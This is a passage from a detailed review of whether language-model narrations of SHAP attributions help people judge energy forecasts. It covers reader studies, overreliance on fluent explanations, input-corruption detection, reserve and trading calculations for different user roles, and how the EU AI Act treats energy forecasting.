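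Lukassen and colleagues classify the first task as a test of forward simulatability, but readers could already see the model's output. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) points out that forward simulatability studies withhold the output because people could otherwise get the answer from it.

Predicting the effect of a change is a better test of understanding, and it is the only one of the four tests in which readers did better than they would have by always giving the same answer. The explanation's estimated benefit was also largest on this test, at 4.6 points. Readers may have had little to gain from the text, which mostly restates the SHAP table they already had. A SHAP value is also a poor guide to the effect of a change, because its sign does not show which way the forecast would move if the input changed.

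### How much noise there is

The first two experiments share two conditions, so comparing their results shows how much scores vary when the condition stays the same. Readers who had the SHAP table and error scores but no explanation were right 41.7% of the time in one experiment and 45.0% in the other. Readers who also had the right explanation scored 39.2% and 47.9%. This 8.8-point difference is larger than any effect of explanations in the four tests.

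Formatting failures account for much of the apparent harm from explanations. In the first experiment, 95 of the 720 responses lacked a usable confidence rating, and the analysis counts all of these as wrong. These failures made up 16% of the responses with an explanation and 11% of those with the same information but no explanation. Without them, the two groups score almost the same, at 46.5% and 46.7%. The second experiment had no such failures.

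The 95% intervals also do not rule out real effects. For predicting a change, the odds ratio was 1.37 (interval 0.79 to 2.37), so the explanation might have cut the odds of a correct answer by about a fifth or more than doubled them. For learning from examples, the interval was 0.75 to 4.61.

Lukassen and colleagues address this with a second analysis, in which they treat odds ratios between 0.84 and 1.20 as no effect in practice. They would conclude that there was no effect if at least 95% of the estimated probability lay in that range. For the real explanations, the share was between 13% and 35%. By their own standard, the experiments found no benefit but did not show that there is none, so the abstract's statement that explanations "do not improve task accuracy" is too strong.

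### Confidence from any text at all

The study's other main claim is that explanations raise confidence whatever they contain. In the first experiment, average confidence was 3.33 among readers who had only the inputs, 3.81 among those who also had the SHAP table and error scores, and 3.92 among those who had the text as well. Most of the increase therefore came from the table and scores, and the 0.11 added by the text was not significant (p = .62).

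Confidence in wrong answers followed the same pattern. It rose from 3.46 to 3.90, which Lukassen and colleagues present as overconfidence, but it had already reached 3.83 before readers saw any explanation.

In the second experiment, the right explanation raised confidence significantly, from 3.81 to 3.95 (p = .002). An explanation of another week raised it to 3.90, just short of significance (p = .051), and the difference between the two kinds of text was not significant (p = .12). Lukassen and colleagues infer that the presence of text matters, not its content. They may be right, but a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the two kinds of text have the same effect.

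The results for each reader make the inference weaker still:

| Reader | No explanation | Right explanation | Another week's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.62 | 3.90 | 3.71 |
| GPT-4o | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.09 |

DeepSeek-R1's confidence rose three times as much with the right explanation as with the swapped one, so the content seems to have affected its judgement. GPT-4o's confidence did not rise with the right explanation but rose slightly with the swapped one, which is stranger and more worrying because the swapped text usually quoted a different forecast from the one GPT-4o was shown. Averaging the two models' results suggests a single effect that neither model clearly showed.

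One result favours the explanations. When readers with an explanation predicted the effect of a change, they were right 71% of the time when they gave the highest confidence rating and 24% of the time when they gave a 3. Readers without an explanation were right 56% and 41% of the time. Confidence was therefore a better guide to correctness among readers with an explanation, although one of the two statistical tests of this difference was not significant.

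### Faithful explanations of corrupted forecasts

The fifth experiment, which used the 60 test weeks with falsified past consumption, produced the study's clearest result. The falsified figure for the previous week was about 51 kWh in the cold season, a fifth below the lowest value in the data, and about 328 kWh in the warm season, a fifth above the highest. Readers classified genuine and falsified cases as reliable or unreliable, according to whether the inputs looked normal.

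| Inputs | Correct without explanation (%) | Correct with explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 95.0 | 98.3 |
| Corrupted | 30.0 | 15.0 |

With an explanation, readers detected half as many corrupted cases, and this difference was highly significant (p = .0003).

The result matters because the attributions matched the forecast and the texts matched the attributions, so a program that compared each text with its SHAP table would have found no error. The important fact was that the inputs were impossible for the season, but a fluent explanation of why the forecast was low made it look normal. Correcting the text through feedback cannot prevent this either.

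Lukassen and colleagues suggest that the narration makes the strange inputs seem reasonable. The harm could also come from the advice the narrator must give on how far to trust the forecast. This advice is based only on error scores from weeks with genuine inputs, so it could mislead a reader about a corrupted week even without the attributions. Rerunning the experiment without the advice would show how much of the harm it causes.

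Nearly all of the fall came from one reader, DeepSeek-R1, whose detection rate dropped from 55% to 29%. GPT-4o detected 5% of corrupted cases without an explanation and 0.8% with one, a small drop because its detection rate was already low.

Explanations also made DeepSeek-R1 less likely to flag genuine weeks, from 10% to 3%. This raises the question of whether the text made it worse at telling the two apart or simply more willing to answer "reliable". A standard measure of the ability to tell them apart is

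$$d' = z(\text{share of corrupted cases flagged}) - z(\text{share of genuine cases flagged})$$

where z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. For DeepSeek-R1, d′ was 1.41 without explanations and 1.29 with them. This is a rough estimate, because it depends on only ten false alarms, but it suggests that the main effect was a general shift towards trust. Such a shift also produces the statistical interaction that Lukassen and colleagues report, in which explanations help on genuine inputs and hurt on corrupted ones.

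How much harm this does depends on how common bad inputs are. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 forecasts have corrupted inputs. At the average rates for both readers, they would miss 7 of the 10 without explanations and 8 or 9 with them, while false alarms would fall from about 50 to about 17. An operator overwhelmed by alarms might welcome that change, but not if a single missed case could cause a power shortage.

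A simple program would have done much better than either reader. It would have caught all 60 corrupted cases by comparing each input with the household's highest and lowest recorded values, because every case has at least three lags outside that range. The readers did not have those values. Lukassen and colleagues propose showing users a separate warning of this kind before the explanation.

### Whether people behave in the same way

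GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 are old by late 2026, and a newer language model might notice that 51 kWh is implausible for a week in January. Poché and colleagues found that language models can answer from general knowledge instead of using the explanation, so they are also uncertain substitutes for people. Lukassen and colleagues expect people to be misled more than language models, because fluent writing influences people more strongly. They did not test this, but several recent studies of other kinds of advice have.

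In the study most similar to the household one, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to decide whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, and three quarters also saw a written explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. The explanations did not significantly change people's accuracy. Neutral explanations made people follow the prediction significantly more often, while extremely persuasive ones had less effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

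Marusich and colleagues found that reliance on wrong predictions had risen at least as much as reliance on right ones. They did not plan this comparison in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. The pattern appeared even though participants learned after every decision whether they had been right. A householder who receives a weekly forecast would get feedback far more slowly.

Explanations can lead readers to give less weight to relevant facts that they have and the model lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had an important fact about each case and knew that the AI lacked it. They still agreed with the AI more often when they saw its reasoning (81.7% of the time) than when they did not (77.3%). A grid operator who knows that a steelworks will shut down tomorrow is in a similar position if the load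 forecast omits the closure.

Part of the reason may be that people judge reasoning by its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that participants' trust depended mainly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and that they continued to trust it when they missed flaws in its reasoning. Making explanations interactive does not necessarily reduce overreliance. He and Aishwarya (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, compared a dashboard of explanations with a chat interface. People understood the system better after using the chat, but both groups relied on the system too much, and overreliance was worse when the chat was powered by language models.

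Professionals may be harder to influence. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) reports on a study of nurse schedulers, who plan ahead under uncertainty as grid operators do. The schedulers welcomed explanations and spent time looking at them, but did not accept significantly more advice or feel significantly more confident. The researchers conclude that the explanations served as reassurance rather than as evidence to weigh.

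### When explanations helped

In some experiments, people made better judgements with explanations. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations improved decisions overall. People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. They overruled wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference that could easily be chance. The researchers warn against concluding that people had become better at telling good advice from bad, because the effect on wrong advice did not differ significantly from the effect on right advice. If explanations make people follow advice more whether it is right or wrong, they improve decisions when the advice is usually right and worsen them when it is usually wrong.

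*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this more directly by making exactly half the advice wrong. About 25 participants in each group judged a language model's answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems that most of them could not solve themselves.

| What participants saw with the answer | Accepted right answers (%) | Accepted wrong answers (%) | Difference (points) |
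|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4 | 54.2 | 6.2 |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0 | 58.0 | 16.0 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7 | 46.9 | 20.8 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0 | 54.0 | 21.0 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0 | 51.0 | 15.0 |

In Palod and colleagues' study, every kind of explanation more than doubled the gap between how often people accepted right answers and how often they accepted wrong ones. The gap was as large with the full trace as with arguments for and against, so the figures do not support the study's conclusion that only those arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. One-sided arguments were the only kind that increased acceptance of wrong answers, and by only 3.8 points.

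With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, a difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 7 points, so neither the 3.8-point increase from one-sided arguments nor the 7.3-point fall from two-sided ones is clearly more than chance. Two-sided explanations are still the most promising format in the study, because they increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones.

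Participants' ratings were a poor guide to which explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the model in 83% of cases, more than any other kind of explanation, although a separate language model had written it after the answer. They rated the actual reasoning trace helpful in only 57% of cases, but it led to more accurate judgements.

Explanations also helped in an experiment closer to forecasting, a study of stock-price predictions cited in *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), where they improved people's estimates of whether the model was right. The paper also cites an image-classification study in which implausible explanations led people to underestimate the model's accuracy. This second effect could be a problem in energy, because a faithful explanation of a good forecast may contain surprising attributions. The explanation for 9 November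 would contain some if it reported every lag, and a reader could reject the forecast for that reason.

None of these experiments asked people to use an energy forecast, and most asked them to either accept or reject an answer. An operator can adjust a load forecast by any amount, so over-reliance could mean correcting it too little, such as lowering it by 50 MW for a factory closure that will reduce demand by 200 MW. To measure this, researchers would have to record how far operators move each forecast with and without an explanation, and compare the adjusted forecasts with the actual load.

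## How far each kind of user should rely on an explanation

Calibrated reliance means trusting good forecasts and doubting bad ones. A grid operator who distrusts a good load forecast pays for unneeded reserve power, and one who accepts a bad forecast may run short of power. An explanation that only increases trust helps the first operator but harms the second.

### Trust in the forecast and trust in its explanation

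The best evidence of a forecast's accuracy is how far similar forecasts have missed. Evidence that a forecast is accurate is not evidence that its explanation is faithful, or vice versa.

If the load model repeats last Tuesday's 900 MW and the narrator attributes the forecast to hot weather, the explanation is false even if the forecast proves accurate. An operator who only has to decide how much power to buy is not harmed by believing it. But suppose the weather service then predicts a cooler day. The operator reruns the model, gets 900 MW again, and wrongly concludes that the cooler weather will make no difference to demand.

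An explanation needs to be more faithful when the user will act on the reason it gives than when the user will act only on the forecast. Someone buying reserves mainly needs a forecast whose errors have been measured. A building manager who replaces a chiller because the explanation gave it as the cause needs that reason to have been tested.

### What energy users want and how they respond

*Explainability Requirements for Time Series Forecasts* (2024) tested whether five types of explanation helped 23 participants at a mid-sized German energy company understand forecasts. Decision trees and charts of each input's importance helped, while written explanations tended to confuse people. Five examples are weak evidence about whole formats, because a text's wording alone can confuse readers, and the researchers warn that preferences may differ between companies. Still, the result is evidence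 against assuming that energy professionals find prose easier than charts.

Homeowners were the intended audience in a larger survey. Leuthe, Mirlach and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging explainable AI for informed building retrofit decisions*, asked 137 people to rate seven explanations of predicted yearly energy use in German houses. Three of the explanations displayed a simple model in full. The other four described a neural network, using SHAP, LIME and two kinds of plot that show how the average prediction changes with one input. None used a language model. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, were:

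| Explanation | Model it explains | Satisfaction | Perceived fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Itself | 5.42 | 4.72 |
| Decision tree | Itself | 5.65 | 4.77 |
| QLattice (a fitted formula) | Itself | 4.33 | 4.22 |
| Partial dependence plot | Neural network | 5.10 | 4.92 |
| Accumulated local effects plot | Neural network | 4.61 | 4.49 |
| LIME | Neural network | 4.78 | 4.57 |
| SHAP | Neural network | 4.92 | 4.74 |

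"Perceived fidelity" is the average of people's answers to two questions, which asked whether they could trust the predictions given the explanation and whether they would feel confident in renovation advice justified by it. Neither question measures whether the explanation matches the model. The first three explanations match perfectly because each one is the model, yet one of them received the lowest fidelity rating in the survey. The partial dependence plot received the highest, although it only summarises the neural network's average behaviour.

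Ratings varied with knowledge of machine learning. The 15 self-described experts gave the four neural-network explanations an average of 4.48 for satisfaction and fidelity combined, while the 50 people with no such knowledge gave them 4.74. For the decision tree, the experts gave 5.85 and the novices 4.84. These gaps are approximate because the groups are small and the published subgroup figures for SHAP do not average to its overall score. Leuthe and colleagues suggest that people without expertise may be satisfied with an illustrative explanation because they don't know what it leaves out, but say their results do not establish this.

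The survey also found that the decision tree, whose forecasts can be explained exactly, had a typical error about 4% larger than the neural network's. A company advising homeowners might accept the larger error to avoid needing a separate attribution method.

The closest comparison for language-model text comes from outside energy. In a master's thesis at Leiden University, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, Pourghasem (2025) explained how a neural network recognised activities such as walking or sitting from motion-sensor data. Twelve people compared texts generated by fixed rules with texts generated by a language model. The rule-based texts took their content directly from the attributions, so they were guaranteed to be faithful to them. Yet the nine non-experts rated the language model's texts as more faithful, and participants preferred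 those texts in 77.8% of responses.

Pourghasem suggests that people judged the rule-based texts less faithful because those texts were less clear, which fits the earlier finding that readers' ratings measure plausibility. The statistical tests treat the non-experts' 108 responses as independent, although each person gave twelve of them, so the evidence is weaker than the very small p-values imply. Experts chose text and charts together as the most helpful format in 81% of their responses, and non-experts did so in 68% of theirs. An energy company could provide both so that readers can compare the text with the numbers.

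### When 5% of forecasts rest on bad inputs

The experiment with falsified past consumption makes it possible to estimate how much a reader's approval is worth. Suppose 5% of forecasts rest on corrupted inputs. A reader with an explanation flags 15% of these and 1.7% of normal forecasts. A reader without one flags 30% and 5%. For 10,000 forecasts, this gives:

| Outcome | Without explanation | With explanation |
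|---|---|---|
| Corrupted and flagged | 150 | 75 |
| Corrupted and missed | 350 | 425 |
| Normal but flagged | 475 | 162 |
| Normal and accepted | 9,025 | 9,338 |
| Chance that an accepted forecast is corrupted | 3.7% | 4.4% |
| Chance that a flagged forecast is corrupted | 24% | 32% |

In general, if b is the share of corrupted forecasts, h the share of these that the reader flags, and f the share of normal forecasts that the reader flags, then

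$$P(\text{corrupted} \mid \text{not flagged}) = \frac{b(1-h)}{b(1-h) + (1-b)(1-f)}$$

Before anyone reads a forecast, the chance that it is corrupted is 5%. Approval by a reader with an explanation lowers the chance only to 4.4%, so approval provides very little protection. Approval by a reader without an explanation lowers it slightly more. The explanation makes flags more reliable, because it reduces false alarms by a larger share than correct flags.

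These rates come from language-model readers and deliberately extreme inputs, so people may do better or worse. Lukassen and colleagues also report that higher confidence went with lower accuracy on corrupted cases, whether or not the readers had an explanation, so a reader's confidence was not a sign that the reader was right.

If checking a forecast's inputs costs c and acting on a corrupted forecast costs L, a check is worthwhile when the chance of corruption times L exceeds c. For forecasts that a reader has already accepted, L must be at least 23 times c if the reader saw an explanation and 27 times c if not. A ten-euro check is therefore worthwhile even after a reader has accepted the forecast if acting on a corrupted one could cost thousands of euros.

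### What to check, and in what order

The first checks should be those that can make the rest unnecessary. If the inputs are wrong, there is no point in refining the description of how the forecaster used them.

Lukassen and colleagues propose a separate warning for unusual inputs, which could use high and low percentiles of the training data as its bounds. The warning should appear before the explanation, so that readers know an input is unusual before a fluent account can make it look normal.

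Such a check takes almost no computation, but it produces false alarms. Suppose the program warns whenever one of the household's seven lags falls outside the middle 98% of past values. If unusual weeks occur at random, about 13% of normal forecasts will trigger a warning, because each unusual week remains among the lags for seven weeks. If the warning named the unusual week, the user could dismiss repeat warnings about it.

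The check misses values that are normal over the year but wrong for the season. Seasonal bounds would help, though 140 weeks of training data contain only two or three examples of each calendar week. The check also misses facts that are not in the inputs, such as a factory closure.

A language model could also screen the forecast. *The Forecast Critic* (2025) reports that language models can recognise forecasts with false spikes, unreasonable trends or shifted values, though somewhat less well than a human expert. Such screening would catch some faults in the forecaster but might miss corrupted inputs, because a forecast based on a false history can look reasonable beside that history.

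**2. A forecast should come with a prediction interval and its past coverage.** An interval is a range that should contain the outcome a stated share of the time. Coverage is the share of past intervals that contained the outcome. The interval comes before the reasons because, if it is too wide for the decision, explaining the forecast won't make it narrower.

A company can build a simple 90% interval by taking the middle 90% of the forecaster's errors on data not used in training and adding them to the new forecast. The display should show, for example, that 53 of the last 60 intervals contained the actual consumption. The main drawback is waiting for enough outcomes. With 60 independent forecasts, a correct 90% interval could easily show coverage from 82% to 98%. Average coverage can also hide poor performance on rare days, so a grid operator should ask for a separate figure for heatwaves.

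The numbers, directions and ranks in an explanation should be checked automatically against the attributions. This takes at least one extra language-model call per explanation, and more if the text needs rewriting. The check misses exaggerated words, unsupported causes and errors in the attributions themselves.

A program should also choose which inputs the narrator may mention. In one of Pourghasem's tests, the narrator received every attribution and a threshold for importance. When no attribution was important, it often named some as important anyway, and the texts averaged 2.6 out of 5 for faithfulness. The average was 5 when a program passed on only the influential attributions or stated that there were none. Each average covers only ten texts, which were rated within the project. An energy narrator must be able to report that nothing stands out on days when every attribution is small.

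An explanation should mark causal sentences as inference unless someone has tested them. "Temperature contributed +30 MW" reports an attribution, while "People are turning on their air conditioning" is an inference, even if it is probably true. Putting the two in separate parts of the explanation lets readers tell them apart.

In the motion-sensor study, the narrator sometimes described a high attribution as a high sensor reading. It wrote about strong acceleration when the numbers showed only that acceleration was important to the model. The same mistake in energy would be to claim that a day is hot because temperature has a large attribution. An instruction not to infer sensor readings or movements stopped these errors in the samples that Pourghasem examined. Such rules make the text drier and leave fewer useful guesses in it. Readers may also ignore the labels.

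**5. Changing the named input and rerunning the forecaster** comes last because it matters mainly to users who will act on the stated reason. A large attribution does not guarantee that changing the input will change the forecast. When Lukassen and colleagues altered the three inputs with the largest attributions, the forecast moved by less than 5% in 8 of 60 weeks. Some of the changes may have cancelled each other out, but the language-model readers predicted the small effect in only 19% to 25% of their answers for those weeks.

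Rerunning a forecast with changed inputs takes a fraction of a second for a tree ensemble, but a language-model forecaster may need dozens of runs for each version of the prompt. The supplier of the language model that writes the explanation may also lack access to the forecaster. Even a clear result describes only the forecaster, and it can be misleading if the combination of inputs is unrealistic.

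Lukassen and colleagues also suggest formats that make readers think before they accept a forecast, such as arguments against it, but call their effect an open question.

### Grid operators, traders, building managers and households

*LLM-Agent-Based Renewable Energy Forecasting Using Edge and IoT Data* (Manjunath and Pruefer, 2026) reviews 52 studies and distinguishes users by the forecasts they need. Real-time balancing requires probabilities for the next hour or less, while day-ahead bidding requires a forecast with a confidence interval. According to the review, nobody has empirically studied how operators and language-model agents should divide the work. Advice for each role therefore has to be inferred from how its decisions are structured.

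**A grid operator buying reserves** can calculate the amount from the forecast distribution, the range of possible loads with a probability for each. Let c be the cost of holding one more megawatt of reserve for an hour, and V the cost of being one megawatt short for that hour. The extra megawatt is worth buying as long as the chance of needing it, multiplied by V, is greater than c. The operator should therefore stop when

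$$P(\text{load} > \text{forecast} + \text{reserve}) = \frac{c}{V}$$

If c is €20 and V is €1,000, the acceptable chance of a shortage is 2%. For a 900 MW forecast whose errors are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 40 MW, the operator needs a reserve of 2.05 × 40 = 82 MW. Rules may also require operators to hold a minimum reserve.

The explanation does not appear in this calculation. It should change the reserve only if it leads the operator to information that changes the distribution:

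| What the operator learns | Change in the distribution | Capacity to secure (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| The text credits hot weather, which the forecaster already used | None | 982 |
| The forecaster used 30 °C, but the latest weather forecast is 33 °C, and a rerun gives 930 MW | Centre rises by 30 MW | 1,012 |
| No input records tomorrow's closure of a factory that uses 50 MW | Centre falls by 50 MW | 932 |
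| On past heatwave days, the errors had a standard deviation of 60 MW | Spread increases by half | 1,023 |

The first mistake is the most tempting, because an operator who reads a vivid account of the heatwave may add a margin for heat that the forecast already includes.

The same method gives a value for the input warning. Suppose the 4.4% chance of corruption applied to this operator and corrupted inputs raised the standard deviation of the errors to 150 MW. Keeping the chance of a shortage at 2% would then require about 95 MW of reserve instead of 82. A warning system that caught every corrupted case would save about 13 MW, or €260 an hour. The difference between a 4.4% and a 3.7% chance of corruption is worth only about 2 MW, so finding bad inputs matters far more here than reading the explanation.

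Whether a forecast is too high or too low also matters. For an operator buying reserves, forecasting too much renewable output usually costs more than forecasting too little, because the operator has to replace the missing wind or solar power at short notice. Manjunath and Pruefer write that forecasting too little typically costs more.

**A trader** also acts on the distribution, but can choose not to trade. Suppose a trader can buy tomorrow's power now for €60 per MWh, and the forecaster predicts €70 in the day-ahead auction. Hertel and colleagues' German price model had a typical error of €33. If errors follow a bell curve with that spread, the auction price will fall below €60 in about 38% of such cases, however convincing the explanation of the forecast is. Real prices also have more extreme spikes than a bell curve allows.

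The trader should mainly use the explanation to look for outdated inputs, such as a power station that has failed since the forecaster ran, and then ask for a new forecast. The trader can also record each trade that the explanation changed and the one they would otherwise have made. Comparing the profits of the two over several months would measure the explanation's usefulness more directly than any rating.

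**A building manager** often acts on the reason an explanation gives, for example by changing a setpoint or replacing equipment, and so needs the most evidence that the reason is right. The explanation can suggest which input to investigate. Rerunning the forecaster with that input changed then shows whether the forecast depends on it, and a trial in the building shows whether changing it affects actual energy use.

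Trials can take a long time. Suppose energy use on comparable afternoons has a standard deviation of 8%, and a new setpoint saves 5%. The manager would need about 40 afternoons at each setting for an 80% chance of detecting the saving at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 10% saving would take about ten afternoons at each setting.

A manager cannot try out a renovation in this way. A SHAP value for insulation describes how far the building's current insulation moved the prediction for that building away from the average, not how much new insulation would save. The manager therefore needs an engineering calculation before spending the money, however confident the explanation makes people feel.

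**A household** has less at stake. The forecast for 9 November was 33 kWh too low, which would cost about €8 at €0.25 per kWh, too little to justify an hour of checking. To plan for a bill, a household would only need a short display showing the expected consumption, a range, how often past ranges contained the actual consumption, and any warning about the input data.

Fixed templates can produce that display without inventing reasons, but readers may find them less appealing than a language model's prose. The household should not use the explanation to decide which appliance to replace, because the forecaster has no information about individual appliances.

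### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes detailed duties on high-risk AI systems. In electricity supply, a system is high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in managing and operating the supply. Under the draft guidelines, as summarised by the law firm McCann FitzGerald in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a safety component must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, and the authorities must have designated the organisation using it as a critical entity. The same software can therefore be high-risk at one company and not at another.

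Most energy forecasts fall outside this definition. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page lists these examples as not high-risk:

- forecasting energy demand to optimise the grid, where separate systems handle the core safety functions
- an assistant that predicts consumption at transmission, regional or local level
- forecasts of grid imbalances, for example at 15-minute intervals, under human supervision

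The last example is surprising because the European Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead operators and market participants and affect grid stability, yet sees no direct link between the system and potential harm. A forecasting system would be more likely to count as a safety component if it automatically disconnected customers to protect an overloaded transformer. Adding a written explanation to an ordinary load forecast would not by itself give it a protective function.

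Anomaly detection is harder to classify. The same page treats it as high-risk when it supports decisions about critical functions such as load distribution, grid stability or shutdowns, but not when a human operator checks the anomalies and uses them to inform decisions. An input warning for a demand forecaster is probably not high-risk, but a company that also used it to guide shutdowns should seek legal advice.

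The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission also notes that its examples are not exhaustive and may change.

For high-risk systems, Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires enough transparency for the organisations using them to interpret the output. Article 14 requires effective human oversight, and the people responsible must be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. A fluent explanation could help meet the transparency requirement but make effective oversight harder.

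Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk systems, but it excludes critical infrastructure. The exception, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, applies to systems under point 2 of Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. Steptoe, another law firm, confirms that it covers safety components in the supply of electricity. A customer who loses power because of such a system therefore cannot use Article 86 to demand an explanation. Even where the right applies, it concerns the system's role and the main elements of the decision, and the wording does not require anyone to test whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

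The start date for the rules on high-risk systems in Annex III, including those for electricity supply, has moved to 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products now apply from 2 August 2028. McCann FitzGerald adds that Annex III systems already in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. It says public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.
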